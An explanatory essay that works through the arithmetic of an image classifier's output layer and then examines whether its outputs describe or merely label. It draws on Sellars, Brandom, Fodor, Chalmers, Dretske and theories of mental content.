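# Do Classifier Outputs Describe Things or Only Label Them?

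## What a classifier computes and what is in question

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as dog, wolf and cat. Online shops can use one to sort product photographs, and similar programs filter spam or choose among possible diagnoses. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants a computer has tuned on examples already sorted by people. They can be very reliable. PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights*, the catalogue of a widely used software library, lists networks that choose the same class as the human sorters, out of a thousand, for up to 88 per cent of test pictures.

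When an image classifier prints "dog" beside a photograph, most people read the word as a description of what the photograph shows. Whether it is a description depends on what describing requires. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars argued in 1958 that words describe only because something follows from applying them, and that otherwise they merely label. Brandom's *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism* (2018) defends that view for an audience that includes artificial intelligence researchers. Other philosophers hold that what a state is about depends on its causes, history or use, and give inference a smaller role or none.

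### From pixels to a class name

A network with three classes receives a photograph of a dog as a list of numbers, x, the brightness values of its pixels. A colour picture 224 pixels square yields 150,528 of them. The list then passes through the hidden layers, the stages between input and output. Each layer consists of many units. Every unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The most popular such function, according to the chapter *Multilayer Perceptrons* in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. In a network for images, the early layers may come to detect edges, while later ones respond to parts of objects.

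Call the list of numbers in the last hidden layer h. The output layer turns it into one score per class:

z = Wh + b

W is a grid of weights with one row for each class, and b holds one bias for each class. Suppose h is (2, 1), the biases are zero, and the rows of W are (1, 1) for dog, (1, −1) for wolf and (−1, 2) for cat. The dog score is then 1×2 + 1×1 = 3, the wolf score is 1×2 − 1×1 = 1, and the cat score is −1×2 + 2×1 = 0.

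Scores can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function converts them into positive numbers that sum to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the classes. For scores of 3, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which total 23.80, so the probabilities are about 0.84 for dog, 0.11 for wolf and 0.04 for cat. Only the differences between scores matter, so scores of 103, 101 and 100 would give the same probabilities.

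Reading 0.84 as the network's confidence that the animal is a dog requires care, because halving all three scores changes the probabilities to 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14 but leaves dog on top. Engineers have to check on fresh data whether the computed probabilities match how often the network is right, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* points out.

The program then picks the class with the highest score. Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so a program that needs only the top class can skip it. The result is a class index, which is a position in the output list (0 for the first row of W, 1 for the second, 2 for the third). The program computes this index without using the words "dog", "wolf" and "cat".

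Class names enter at the end. In PyTorch's sample code, one line finds the position of the highest probability and stores it as a "class_id", and a later line uses that integer to look up a class name in a separate list called "categories". Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data, publishes such a list as a separate file for ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Anyone could edit the names in that file without changing any score. Index 134, among the water birds, and index 517, among the man-made objects, are both named "crane", so the two classes can be told apart by index but not by name.

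The real list also has no entry for plain "dog". It has 118 breeds, from Chihuahua at index 151 to Mexican hairless at 268, with golden retriever at 207. Timber wolf is at 269. The entries are sorted by their identification codes in WordNet, a database of English word meanings. The three-class network is simpler than any classifier in use, but it gets from image to index to name in the same way.

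### How training ties an index to dogs

Before training, the weights are random, and index 0 has no particular connection to dogs. Training examples supply that connection by pairing pictures with numbers. One example in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet* pairs an image file with the entry "label: 23", where 23 is the index for vulture. The training set contains 1,281,167 such pairs, and people annotated the images.

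For each example the computer runs the network forward and measures how badly it did, using the cross-entropy loss:

L = −log p_y

Here y is the training label, the class index attached to that picture, and p_y is the probability that the network computed for that index. The lower this probability, the larger the loss. For the scores above, the loss is −log 0.84, or about 0.17, if the training label is dog, about 2.17 if it is wolf, and about 3.17 if it is cat.

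The computer next calculates how the loss would change with each score, which is the computed probability minus the target. The target is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other. For the dog photograph, this gives roughly −0.16, 0.11 and 0.04. A training step therefore raises the dog score and lowers the other two, with a larger push on the wolf score because wolf had the higher probability of the two. The computer passes the correction back through the hidden layers, adjusts all the weights slightly, and goes on to further examples.

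Two features of this procedure are relevant to what an output could mean. First, the targets for dog, wolf and cat are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and any two of these are equally far apart. The labels therefore don't indicate that dogs are more like wolves than like cats, and if the network ends up treating them that way, it learned the similarity from the pictures. Second, training lowers the loss by making the outputs match the annotators' sorting. If annotators put 60 of 100 similar blurry photographs under dog and 40 under wolf, the average loss on such photographs is lowest when the network computes 0.6 for dog and 0.4 for wolf. Where the annotators sort well, matching their sorting also means matching the facts about dogs.

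The cross-entropy formula is the same whatever is being classified. PyTorch's manual page for *CrossEntropyLoss* specifies the target as either a class index or a set of class probabilities, and its first code example computes the loss on indices chosen at random.

### Two senses of "label"

Engineers use the word "label" loosely, which does no harm in engineering. Google's *Supervised Learning*, an introductory course page, describes a label as the "answer" for a training example. PyTorch's object detection code stores predicted class indices under "labels". The ImageNet card says that the class labels are in English, where "labels" can only mean the class names.

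The word "label" causes confusion once Sellars comes in, because he uses it differently from machine learning. For Sellars, a mere label is a sign that someone or something applies to things reliably but from which nothing follows. A description is a classification that has consequences for what else one may conclude or do. A training label is a piece of data defined by its place in the training procedure, and calling it a "label" doesn't settle whether anything follows from it.

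Confusing training labels with labels in Sellars's sense makes it easy to argue badly about what a network does. A network that learned from labels is not thereby limited to labelling. The annotator who files a photograph under "dog" usually knows that dogs are animals and that they are not cats, so by Sellars's standard she is describing the photograph, even though only the integer 0 reaches the training file. Her describing the photographs also doesn't show that a network trained to agree with her describes them. Either conclusion about the network might be true, but it needs support beyond the word "label".

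### Content, vehicle, misrepresentation and inferential role

Machine-learning researchers freely say that a network "represents" dogs. Landau and Keren (2026) distinguish two meanings of this claim in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. In engineering, a representation is an internal encoding of data that a model can use for some operation, and h meets that standard without further argument. Philosophers usually require that a state have content, as well as vary with some feature of the world.

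Content is what a state or sign represents and can be correct or mistaken about. The vehicle is the physical or computational item that carries the content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's post for people who study the insides of AI models, applies this distinction to image classifiers. In the three-class network, the candidate vehicles are the pattern of numbers in h, the dog score of 3, and the winning index 0. The candidate content is that the photograph shows a dog. A vehicle need not resemble what it represents, and two networks could carry the same content in quite different numbers. Finding the vehicle is also not enough to identify the content, because a researcher might locate exactly which units respond when a dog appears and still not know whether they represent dogs or just fluffy-looking things.

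A state misrepresents the world when the world does not fit its content. Landau and Keren give the example of a horse that, in poor light, sets off the activation that dogs normally do. The activation is mistaken if it means "dog", but correct if it means "dog, or horse in poor light". If a theory lets content expand to cover whatever causes the state, the state can never be wrong, and the theory loses the difference between representing a thing and merely reacting to it.

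Engineers have their own notion of error, which is easy to mistake for misrepresentation. They count an output as wrong when the index differs from the annotated one. The catalogue's figure of 88 per cent is a rate of agreement in that sense. For the other 12 per cent, the count establishes a mismatch between two integers. To call each mismatch a misrepresentation, one has to add that the output had a content and that the picture failed to fit it. (The annotator may have been the one who slipped.)

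A claim's inferential role consists of what it follows from, what follows from it, and what it rules out. "It is a dog" follows from "it is a beagle", implies "it is an animal", and rules out "it is a cat". These are material inferences, which means they are good because of what words like "dog" and "beagle" mean, not because of their logical form. For Brandom, this role gives a claim the kind of meaning that matters for thought.

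The word "inference" can also mislead here. In machine learning, it ordinarily means running a trained network on a new input, and PyTorch calls the resizing of a picture beforehand an "inference transform". A network can perform inference in this sense without ever drawing a conclusion in Brandom's sense. The three-class network outputs an index, and nothing inside the network goes on to use that index as a premise. Such a system is a bare classifier. Bare classifiers are the hard case for the view that classifier outputs describe things, so anyone who rejects that view would naturally start with them.

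### Three questions in one

Asking whether the output "dog" means anything raises at least three questions. Does the output have any content? If so, is it the content that the class name suggests? And does the output describe the object in the photograph? People on either side can talk past each other by answering different questions.

Suppose the output has content, so that it can be right or wrong about the picture. It might still not represent dogs as such. Perhaps the winning index, 0, represents a furry shape with a long muzzle. It would then be correct about many wolves and wrong about a freshly shorn poodle, although the table would print "dog" whenever index 0 won. The class name records what the designers wanted the index to represent. Evidence that the index does represent this has to come from the network's causes, training, structure or use, depending on which theory of content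 one accepts.

Suppose next that the name is also right, so that index 0 represents all dogs and only dogs, and is in error whenever a wolf activates it. It is still an open question whether the output describes anything. By Sellars's definition, the output describes only if something follows from it, and an index can be correct about every dog without anything in the system following from it. Someone who thinks that describing a thing is just attributing a property to it, truly or falsely, will say that the output already describes. The two views differ on what describing requires, and no further fact about how well index 0 matches dogs would settle that. Brandom is willing to let others count purely classificatory labels as concepts of a kind, provided they do not also credit those labels with the features of descriptions.

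Even if an output describes something, the class name may not say what the description is. Suppose a pet door unlocks whenever the network returns index 0, which is named "dog" but responds to anything furry and low to the ground. The output now has a practical consequence, which is the sort of thing Brandom accepts as turning a label into a description. But if the output does describe the visitor, it may not describe it as a dog.

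## The argument that description needs consequences

The idea that consequences turn a label into a description comes from the last pages of *Counterfactuals, Dispositions, and the Causal Modalities* (Sellars, 1958), an essay about causes and laws of nature. Sellars writes that words describe objects, and do not merely label them, only because they "locate these objects in a space of implications". He means this to hold even for words like "red", which might seem to require only the ability to recognise a visible feature.

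### Describing and explaining

Much of Sellars's essay deals with statements such as "If you had scratched that match, it would have lit". He argues that people support such statements with what they know about how kinds of things behave, for example that dry matches light when scratched if there is enough oxygen. On this view, accepting a law of nature means being ready to draw certain inferences. Someone who accepts that one planet in a hundred came from outside its solar system is ready to infer the same proportion for any group of planets not yet examined.

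Sellars writes the sentence about labels while discussing the principle that every change has a cause. He thinks the principle lets us ask "What is its cause?" about whatever any descriptive word in science applies to, now or in the future, and he denies that it is a very general description of the world. He says that describing and explaining are different but inseparable. Calling something a match already places it among the things that light when scratched, which lets us predict that it will light or explain why it did.

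Sellars's implications therefore go well beyond dictionary definitions. They include facts people had to discover, such as that matches light when scratched. He does not argue for the sentence about labels in this essay, but a footnote cites his earlier essay *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* in support. He also gives no example of a word that merely labels. The best-known examples are Brandom's.

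### From rusting iron to a parrot

Brandom (2008), in *How Analytic Philosophy Has Failed Cognitive Science*, starts from the widest notion of classifying, in which a thing classifies whenever it responds differently to different things. Iron, for example, classifies its surroundings by rusting in some and not in others. Since nearly everything classifies in this sense, such classifying cannot be what distinguishes thinking.

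One could add conditions to narrow the range of responses that count. The classical British empiricists required the response to be a conscious state. More recent theories, which explain content by the information that a state carries, can require that the system learned what to respond to. Brandom thinks that such conditions still miss what makes a classification a description. He imagines a wand that lights up whenever it points at something "grivey". Its owner finds that speakers, doorknobs and cats are grivey, while microphones, window shades and dogs are not. She can now apply the word without error, but she has no idea what she learns about a thing by finding that it is grivey.

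Brandom thinks the problem is that nothing follows from calling a thing grivey. He says a description is "classification with consequences", and supports this with a second case. Someone clearing out an attic finds boxes with red, yellow and green stickers, and can tell only that boxes with the same colour sticker have something in common. Then she learns that the owner used red for boxes to throw away, green for boxes to keep, and yellow for boxes that needed more sorting. The stickers haven't changed, but now she can read them as descriptions of the boxes.

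The third case is a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" at red things. It does not know that red things are coloured, or that they cannot be green all over, so its squawk is also only a label. A listener may still treat the squawk as a sign that something red is nearby, as she might treat the click of a photocell. Brandom concludes that a word must have consequences in order to describe, even if people apply it just by looking.

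These examples rest on a general view of meaning that Brandom takes from the British philosopher Michael Dummett. An expression has circumstances of application, in which using it is right, and consequences of application, which follow from using it. A theory that considers only one of the two will get meanings wrong. Brandom compares "I will write a book about Hegel" with "I foresee that I will write a book about Hegel". If we make "foresee" slightly more precise, a speaker is entitled to say either sentence in exactly the same circumstances. But only the first implies that lightning will not strike the speaker dead in the next minute.

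The Hegel example shows that circumstances alone do not settle what a sentence says, but it does not show that a sentence without consequences would say nothing. Brandom grants that one can also express the difference between the two sentences as a difference in their truth conditions, so someone who explains meaning by truth conditions can accept the example and reject his conclusion.

### The argument in steps

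Brandom still stood by this argument ten years later, when he opened the 2018 lectures with it, almost unchanged. Applied to classifiers, it comes to this:

1. In the widest sense, a thing classifies if it responds differently to different things.
2. Some things that classify in this sense, such as rusting iron, describe nothing.
3. A response that is reliable, and even learned, may still describe nothing, as the wand and the parrot suggest.
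4. A classification describes a thing only if something follows from it, about what else is true of the thing or about what to do.
5. So a classification from which nothing follows is a mere label, however reliable it is.
6. Inside a bare classifier, nothing follows from the winning index.
7. So the output of a bare classifier, taken by itself, is a mere label.

The argument depends mainly on premise 4. Philosophers who ground content in causes or history can accept the first three premises, since they also deny that rust represents the weather. But they deny that the missing ingredient must be consequences.

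The sticker example gives premise 4 most of its support, because the sorting stays the same and only what the person in the attic knows changes. But we could also say that she learned what a red sticker stands for, namely that the box is rubbish, and learned the consequences as a result. Similarly, if someone told the wand's owner that "grivey" means "once belonged to the previous tenant", she would know at once what she had been finding out. Perhaps she had lacked knowledge of which property the light indicates, and knowledge of the consequences is a by-product. Brandom could answer that "belonged" informs her only because she already knows what follows from a thing's belonging to someone, and the examples are consistent with both accounts.

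These examples are also about people. The wand's owner does not know what she has found out, and she does not seem to be describing anything. But it doesn't follow that the light itself has no content. Under a theory that grounds content in causes, the light could indicate a definite property that she has yet to identify.

### Learning, features and the word "concept"

Brandom adds two remarks that bear on neural networks. The first is that a system does not describe things merely because it learned its responses instead of being born with them. Training tied index 0 to dogs in the three-class network. On Brandom's view, this explains how the network acquired the label but does not make the label a description.

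Brandom's second remark concerns combinations of features. Suppose a system can already detect fur, long muzzles and retractable claws, and learns to respond to any combination of them, such as fur and a long muzzle without retractable claws. Brandom calls this mastery of "compound labels". A network's hidden layers compute weighted sums rather than strict combinations with "and", "or" and "not", but his reason applies to them too. All this structure comes before the output, and he holds that it does not matter to description until it changes what follows from the output. If he is right, greater accuracy or more layers would not by themselves bring a network closer to describing.

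Brandom is willing to let others call mere labels "concepts", even those applied by "some relatively complex computer programs", as long as nobody draws further conclusions from the name. On these terms, a researcher may say that the network has a concept of dogs, but she may not infer that it takes the thing in the photograph to be an animal.

Brandom places two more demanding grades of concept use above description. The first requires using a claim without asserting it, as in "If the red light is on, there is a biscuit in the drawer". Someone who understands this sentence does not go looking for the biscuit while the light is off. The second requires finding patterns across sentences. "Kant admired Kant" and "Rousseau admired Rousseau" share the pattern of admiring oneself, which "Kant admired Rousseau" lacks, though all three use the same verb. Description requires neither ability. A system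 could describe something as a dog without having words for "if" and "not", as long as it could treat one classification as a reason for or against another.

### Richter on machine-learning labels

Florian Richter (2020), in *Inferences and Modal Vocabulary*, applies Brandom's distinction to labels in machine learning. He borrows an example from a programming textbook by John Guttag, in which the task is to recognise reptiles from a list of features. Judging from a cobra and a rattlesnake, reptiles may seem to be cold-blooded, scaly, poisonous and legless, and to lay eggs. A boa constrictor then shows that a reptile need not lay eggs or be poisonous. The remaining features would wrongly include the salmon and exclude the alligator, so the absence of legs has to be dropped too. A rule based on the two features left, scales and cold blood, misses no reptile but still includes the salmon.

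Richter concludes that labelling can only select necessary features of a kind, never a complete set that is also sufficient. Describing goes further because it uses the result of a classification as a premise. His example of a classification is "If it is a blackberry, it may be red and not ripe", and his example of a description is "If it is red and not ripe, it is not edible".

The idea of chaining conditionals captures Brandom's view well and shows that a bare classifier lacks a second conditional that starts from its output. The reptile example is less helpful because it concerns the conditions for applying a label, which Dummett calls circumstances of application. By Brandom's standard, even a perfect list of features would yield only a compound label, so gaps in the list cannot be the reason labels fail to describe. Image networks also don't use such a list, since they learn their features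 from the pictures.

Richter's account has two further problems. He holds that to label something is already to draw an inference, whereas Brandom's wand is supposed to show how someone could label without inferring anything. His formal version of the blackberry chain also puts "possibly" before both the colour and the inedibility, so it implies only that a blackberry may be inedible, which doesn't help someone decide whether to eat a particular one.

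### An inferential role for "dog"

Writing out a small inferential role in full helps show what the wand's owner is missing. Ulf Hlobil and Brandom developed a formal method for this, and *A Category-theoretic Reconstruction of Logical Expressivism* (Brown, 2026) sets out their definitions. The method starts with a set of sentences and a list of the good implications among them. Γ ⊢ Δ means that it is out of bounds to accept everything in Γ while rejecting everything in Δ. If Δ is empty, it means that it is out of bounds to accept all the sentences in Γ together.

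Take five sentences about the same thing: that it is a dog, that it is an animal, that it is a cat, that it barks, and that it is a basenji, which is a breed of dog that seldom barks. Here is part of the list:

| Candidate implication | Good? | Kind of relation |
|---|---|---|
| dog ⊢ animal | yes | something that follows from "dog" |
| basenji ⊢ dog | yes | something that "dog" follows from |
| dog, cat ⊢ | yes | an exclusion |
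| dog ⊢ barks | yes | a defeasible inference |
| dog, basenji ⊢ barks | no | the same inference, defeated |
| dog, basenji ⊢ animal | yes | an inference that survives the addition |

A good inference is defeasible if further information can spoil it. Most formal logics have no defeasible inferences, because they require that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Allen (2026), in *Elenchus*, notes that Hlobil and Brandom drop this requirement, and also the requirement that good inferences can be chained together. The table shows why they might want to. "Basenji" implies "dog", and "dog" implies "barks", but "basenji" does not imply "barks".

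The step from "dog" to "barks" would be logically valid if we added the premise that all dogs bark, but that premise is false. Correcting it would require a list of every exception, including basenjis, newborn puppies and dogs under anaesthetic. *Space of Reasons and Mathematical Model* (Richter, 2020) quotes a passage in which Brandom says that there need not be a complete list of defeaters, the facts that would spoil an inference, that anyone could give in advance. People manage without one because they can tell in practice which added facts would spoil an inference.

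Hlobil and Brandom represent this ability by what they call the range of subjunctive robustness of an implication:

RSR(Γ ⊢ Δ) = {(Θ, Ω) : Γ ∪ Θ ⊢ Δ ∪ Ω is good}

The range of an implication is the set of all pairs of extra premises Θ and extra conclusions Ω with which the implication is good. The range of dog ⊢ animal includes adding "basenji" as a premise, but the range of dog ⊢ barks does not.

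The same operation gives the role of a single sentence. An implication with "dog" alone on the left and nothing on the right is not good, since nothing is wrong with accepting that something is a dog. The set of all additions that would make it good, such as "animal" on the right or "cat" on the left, fixes the role of "dog" as a premise. (Strictly, Brown obtains the role by applying the operation a second time, but this set already determines the result.) When "dog" is alone on the right instead, the set of additions that would make the implication good, such as "basenji" on the left, fixes its role as a conclusion. The content of "dog" is the pair of these roles.

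We can add the wand's word to this scheme as a sixth sentence, "It is grivey", and suppose that it has no interesting connections to the other five. Accepting and rejecting the same sentence is still out of bounds, so grivey ⊢ grivey is good. Apart from that, adding "grivey" as a premise never makes a bad implication good or a good one bad. This is a precise version of Brandom's claim that nothing follows from a mere label.

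The scheme doesn't specify where the list of good implications comes from. In the system that Allen built, a language model suggests that some of a human expert's claims clash, the expert accepts or contests each suggestion, and only the accepted ones enter the list. Similarly, the table for "dog" reflects what English speakers treat as good reasons. We can't infer from it that a network's output has this role just because people have named that output "dog". We would have to show that the network's own processing follows these implications.

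### Which inferences count?

If a word's content is its inferential role, we need to know which inferences belong to that role. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, partly in joint work with Ernest Lepore, argued that this question has no good answer. In *Having Concepts*, Fodor considers the two possible answers.

According to holism, every inference a person draws with a concept helps determine which concept it is. But almost everyone has some odd beliefs about dogs, and so draws some inferences about them that other people do not. If holism is right, no two people share the concept of a dog, and nobody can agree or disagree with anyone else about dogs. Nobody keeps the same concept for long either, since beliefs change all the time. Fodor and Lepore also reject the suggestion that people need only similar concepts, rather than the same ones, to agree or disagree.

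According to molecularism, only some inferences are part of a word's meaning. The step from "dog" to "animal" might be, but the step from "dog" to "likes biscuits" is not. Fodor replies that this requires a distinction between what is true by meaning and what is merely true, and that nobody has been able to say what would put an inference on one side or the other.

In *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, Chalmers (2021) defends molecularism. He thinks the distinction is sound, and that "bachelor" has a special connection to "unmarried" but not to "untidy". The hard part is picking out the special inferences without appealing to what the words mean. He suggests psychological marks, for instance that people find these inferences compelling without basing them on anything else, or that they would never give them up. He admits such marks are imperfect, and calls this the most serious objection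 to his view.

Brandom can resist Fodor's argument in a different way, because he is concerned with the inferences people are committed to, whether or not they draw them. Two people with different beliefs about dogs can be answerable to the same standards for using the word "dog". This allows for shared concepts, but leaves open which standards belong to the word's meaning.

The holism objection is a serious problem for the view that content consists in inferential role. It is less serious for premise 4, which requires only that something follow from a description. One can accept premise 4 without a principled way to separate the inferences that make up a word's meaning from the rest.

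### Does understanding come first?

Fodor also argues that inferentialists have the order of explanation backwards. To draw an inference from "It is a dog", one has to see how its truth bears on the truth of something else, which requires already understanding the sentence. So understanding cannot consist in the ability to infer. For Fodor, having the concept of a dog is being able to think about dogs as such. Being able to think about Granny's favourite animals is not enough, even if those animals are dogs.

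Fodor tests this on "and", which ought to be an easy case for his opponents. Christopher Peacocke had proposed that a person has the concept of conjunction if she finds certain inferences compelling because of their form, such as the inference from "p and q" to "p". Fodor points out that a reflex or some strange disease could make a person accept exactly these inferences. Accepting them shows that she has the concept only if she accepts them because she understands what "and" means, and that understanding is what the proposal was supposed to explain.

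Chalmers answers that some facts about how a thinker moves from one state to another do not depend on what the states are about. A theory can start from these facts and explain content in terms of them. This answer suits a theory about the inferences people are disposed to make. It is harder to adapt to Brandom's theory, which is about the inferences people ought to make, because what one ought to infer from a claim seems to depend on what the claim means. Chalmers does not rule out that Brandom can answer this difficulty, but he does not pursue that reply.

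Fodor may well be right about the order of explanation, but that would not refute premise 4. A description could have consequences because of what it means, and it could also be true that nothing without consequences is a description. Refuting the premise would require a convincing example of a description from which nothing follows, or a theory of content that allows for one.

Fodor's view doesn't help the bare classifier much either. He argues that sorting things correctly is not enough for having a concept. If all dogs barked and nothing else did, someone with only the concept of a barker could sort dogs from non-dogs perfectly. Even sorting correctly in every possible case can fail to settle which concept a person has. Every triangle is a closed figure with three sides, but a person might have one of these concepts without the other. So Fodor and Brandom, who disagree about nearly everything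 else here, agree that reliable sorting does not amount to having the concept *dog*.

### Swapping dogs and cats

Another objection is that inferences alone do not determine what words are about. Chalmers notes that one can often permute the contents of representations without changing the inferential relations among them. Suppose that "dog" implies "animal" and "barks", that "cat" implies "animal" and "meows", and that "dog" and "cat" exclude each other. Now suppose we reinterpret the words, so that "dog" stands for cats, "cat" for dogs, "barks" for meowing and "meows" for barking. All the implications still hold. If we add more words, such as "chases", we only have more words to reinterpret. The pattern of inferences therefore does not settle which word is about dogs.

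Chalmers's solution is a two-tier theory. Something other than inference fixes the content of a few basic concepts, perhaps including those of colour and space. The other concepts get their content from their inferential connections to the basic ones. He credits Karen Neander's *A Mark of the Mental* with pioneering this approach. The book explains the content of perception by the functions of perceptual systems. If words for shapes and colours already have their content, "dog" and "cat" can no longer be swapped, because dogs and cats look different.

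Brandom can reply more briefly that Dummett's circumstances of application need not be inferential. They include situations in which a speaker sees something and rightly says "dog". People say "dog" when they see dogs, and swapping the words breaks that connection. With this reply, Brandom would concede that inferences between sentences are only part of what gives "dog" its meaning, and that reliable responses to dogs are another part. A good classifier already has something like those responses, but if premise 4 is true, it lacks the inferences.

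### How many inferences are enough?

Brandom never says how many consequences a classification must have to describe. One seems to be enough in the attic example, since all that follows from a red sticker is that the box should go. But then the wand's owner seems to have enough too. She has found that dogs are not grivey, so if the wand lights up at a closed box, she can infer that no dog is inside.

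Brandom could say that this inference rests on a regularity she has noticed and not on what "grivey" means. But people also had to notice that matches light when scratched, and Sellars counts that sort of connection among the implications that make "match" a description. The difference between the two words seems to be one of degree. We learn almost nothing about what grivey things are like from a few scattered exclusions, while calling something a match gives us many expectations about what it will do.

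How many inferences are enough also depends on their purpose. Describing something as a dog, and not just as an animal, requires enough inferences and circumstances of application to distinguish "dog" from alternatives such as "cat". If "animal" were all that followed from either word, each would have a consequence, but those consequences would not distinguish them.

Chalmers gives an idea of how few this might be with the concept of knowledge, for which philosophers have never found a definition without counterexamples. He lists five rules. Nobody can know something that is false, or something they do not believe. A justified true belief is normally knowledge. A belief that rests on a falsehood is not knowledge, and one that is right by luck normally isn't either. Applying such a list, with later rules able to override earlier ones that say "normally", would settle a great many cases, although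 hard ones would remain.

Counting is not enough, however. Suppose the trainer teaches the parrot to follow every "That's red" with "That's coloured". The second sentence follows from the first, but this looks like two trained responses in a row. Brandom wants the first classification to serve as a reason for the second. The passages on defeaters that Richter quotes make it clearer what this would take in practice. Brandom argues there that people could not keep their beliefs up to date unless they could tell, for many of their inferences, which new information would undermine them. A system that went from "dog" to "barks", but did not when told that the dog was a basenji, a breed that rarely barks, would be doing something that the parrot with two sentences does not.

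## Content from tracking and from training

Index 0 might be about dogs even if nothing follows from it. It could have that content because dogs reliably cause it, or because training gave it the function of picking out dogs. Theories of this kind set aside how people interpret a sign. If someone deleted the table of class names, index 0 would lose its connection with the word "dog", and these theories are meant to explain what content, if any, it would still have. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) treats the same question as open for the inner states of AI models.

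### Information as certainty

The American philosopher Fred Dretske built a tracking theory on the mathematics of communication. A ringing phone carries the information that someone has dialled its number, because the ringing depends in a lawful way on the dialling. This is so whether or not anyone hears the phone. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines the idea with probabilities. A signal r carries the information that s is F when

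P(s is F | r, k) = 1, and P(s is F | k) < 1

Here s is the item at the signal's source, F is a property, and k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. The signal must make it certain that s is F, and this must not have been certain beforehand. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if the probability of petrol given the reading is exactly 1.

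Dretske gives three reasons for requiring a probability of 1. First, suppose 0.9 were enough. A signal could then carry the information that an animal is a dog and the information that it is young, each with a probability of 0.91, but not the information that it is a young dog, since the probability of both together might be below 0.9. Second, information could be lost in copying, because two links with a probability of 0.91 each can make a chain that falls below 0.9. Third, any lower threshold would be arbitrary. If someone draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, she does not know just from this that it is red, so Dretske sees no reason to say she has the information that it is.

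One objection is that hardly anything is certain, since the spring in the gauge might always break. Dretske replies that we measure what a signal carries against a background we treat as fixed, which he calls the channel conditions. Similarly, we call a refrigerator empty without checking it for dust and molecules. He admits that what we treat as fixed is partly a pragmatic matter. In *Probability and information*, a comment on Dretske's book, Suppes thought that requiring a probability of 1 was a mistake, but not one fatal to the general plan.

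Dretske's account of recognition fits classifiers well. To recognise the letter A, a program has to discard differences in size, colour and orientation and arrive at one type of internal state for every A, which then produces an output label. If it passed on everything it received, it would not be recognising anything. On this account, a network that reduces 150,528 numbers to a single index is at least doing the right sort of thing. The account does not require any further conclusion to be drawn from the index.

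### One hundred photographs

Suppose we test a network on 50 photographs of dogs and 50 of wolves. The invented results below also record whether each photograph shows snow.

| Picture | Output "dog" | Output "wolf" |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, no snow | 43 | 0 |
| Dog, snow | 2 | 5 |
| Wolf, no snow | 10 | 4 |
| Wolf, snow | 0 | 36 |

The network output "dog" for 55 pictures, and 45 of them (82 per cent) showed dogs. If we treat these frequencies as probabilities, the output does not carry the information that there is a dog, because 0.82 is less than 1. It might carry that information in a country without wolves, if the network never confused dogs with any animal that lived there. The possibility of a wolf would then be like the possibility of a broken spring.

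We could also relax the definition. *Naturalising Representational Content* (Shea 2013) describes information as correlation, which only requires that one state change the probability of another. The output "dog" raises the probability of a dog from 0.50 to 0.82, so it carries information about dogs in this sense. But it also raises the probability of a scene without snow from 0.57 to 0.96. The network's two outputs correctly separate dogs from wolves in 85 pictures, and scenes without snow from scenes with snow in 94. If an output were about whatever it correlated with best, "dog" would be about scenes without snow.

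Shea rejects the rule that a state represents whatever it correlates with most closely. A state in an animal's brain may correlate roughly with predators and more closely with a pattern of shadow on the retina, yet predators are the more plausible content. He also points out that any state correlates with many things, so a theory of content has to specify which correlations matter.

Error is a further difficulty. All 55 pictures that produced "dog" show either a dog or a wolf without snow, and only 64 of the 100 pictures fit that description. So even by Dretske's strict definition, the output carries the information that the picture shows a dog or a snowless wolf. If this is its content, the ten wolves were not mistakes. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the "or" that turns an error into a success, as with the horse in poor light. (In this test, "dog or wolf" would be no use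 as a content for Dretske, since every picture shows one or the other and the output tells us nothing new.)

One proposal is that only causes in normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view, fix the content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes Fodor's reply that the state might then mean "dog in good light" instead of "dog". The proposal also might not rule out the ten wolves as causes, since they may all have been standing in good light.

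Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory instead compares how reliably each natural kind, such as a species or a chemical substance, triggers a state, and takes the most reliable one to be the content. In the table, dogs triggered "dog" 90 per cent of the time and wolves 20 per cent, so on this theory the output means dog. It would still mean dog if the test included 500 wolves and 100 of them triggered "dog", outnumbering the 45 dogs that did, because the theory compares rates rather than totals. Scenes without snow triggered "dog" in 53 cases out of 57, or 93 per cent, a higher rate than dogs, and the theory excludes them only because they are not a natural kind. Construction cranes are not a natural kind either, so the theory cannot assign a content to index 517.

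Theories based on probability also face the distality problem of explaining why a state is about an animal and not about something closer to the state in the causal chain, such as light from the animal or the resulting pixels. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, checked eight basic theories that use only probabilities, along with 240 hybrids. Some could solve the disjunction problem and some the distality problem, but none could solve both.

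### Do the wolves depend on the dogs?

Fodor's own solution, the theory of asymmetric dependence, is based on the idea that mistakes depend on successes. On this theory, a state means dog if it is a law that dogs cause the state, and anything else that causes it does so only because dogs do. For example, a fox at dusk can make someone think "dog" only because dogs cause that thought, while dogs would cause it even if foxes never did.

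Fodor adds that the dependence must hold at a single time, so dependence on earlier learning doesn't count. Pavlov's dogs salivated at a bell only because they had first salivated at food, but nobody thinks that salivation means food.

This addition matters for networks because the clearest asymmetry in a trained network is historical. Wolves activate index 0 because training on dogs shaped the weights. After training, pictures of wolves and dogs pass through those weights in the same way, regardless of how the weights came about.

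To find an asymmetry in the present, we have to ask what would happen if an engineer changed the network now. She could probably retrain it so that dogs still activated index 0 but wolves no longer did, as Fodor's theory requires. But she could break the link with dogs in more than one way. If she removed the network's sensitivity to fur and muzzles, neither dogs nor wolves would activate the index. If she trained it to put dogs under a new index, wolves pictured without snow might still activate the old one. Fodor needs the first kind of change to count and the second not to, but nothing in the network determines which should count.

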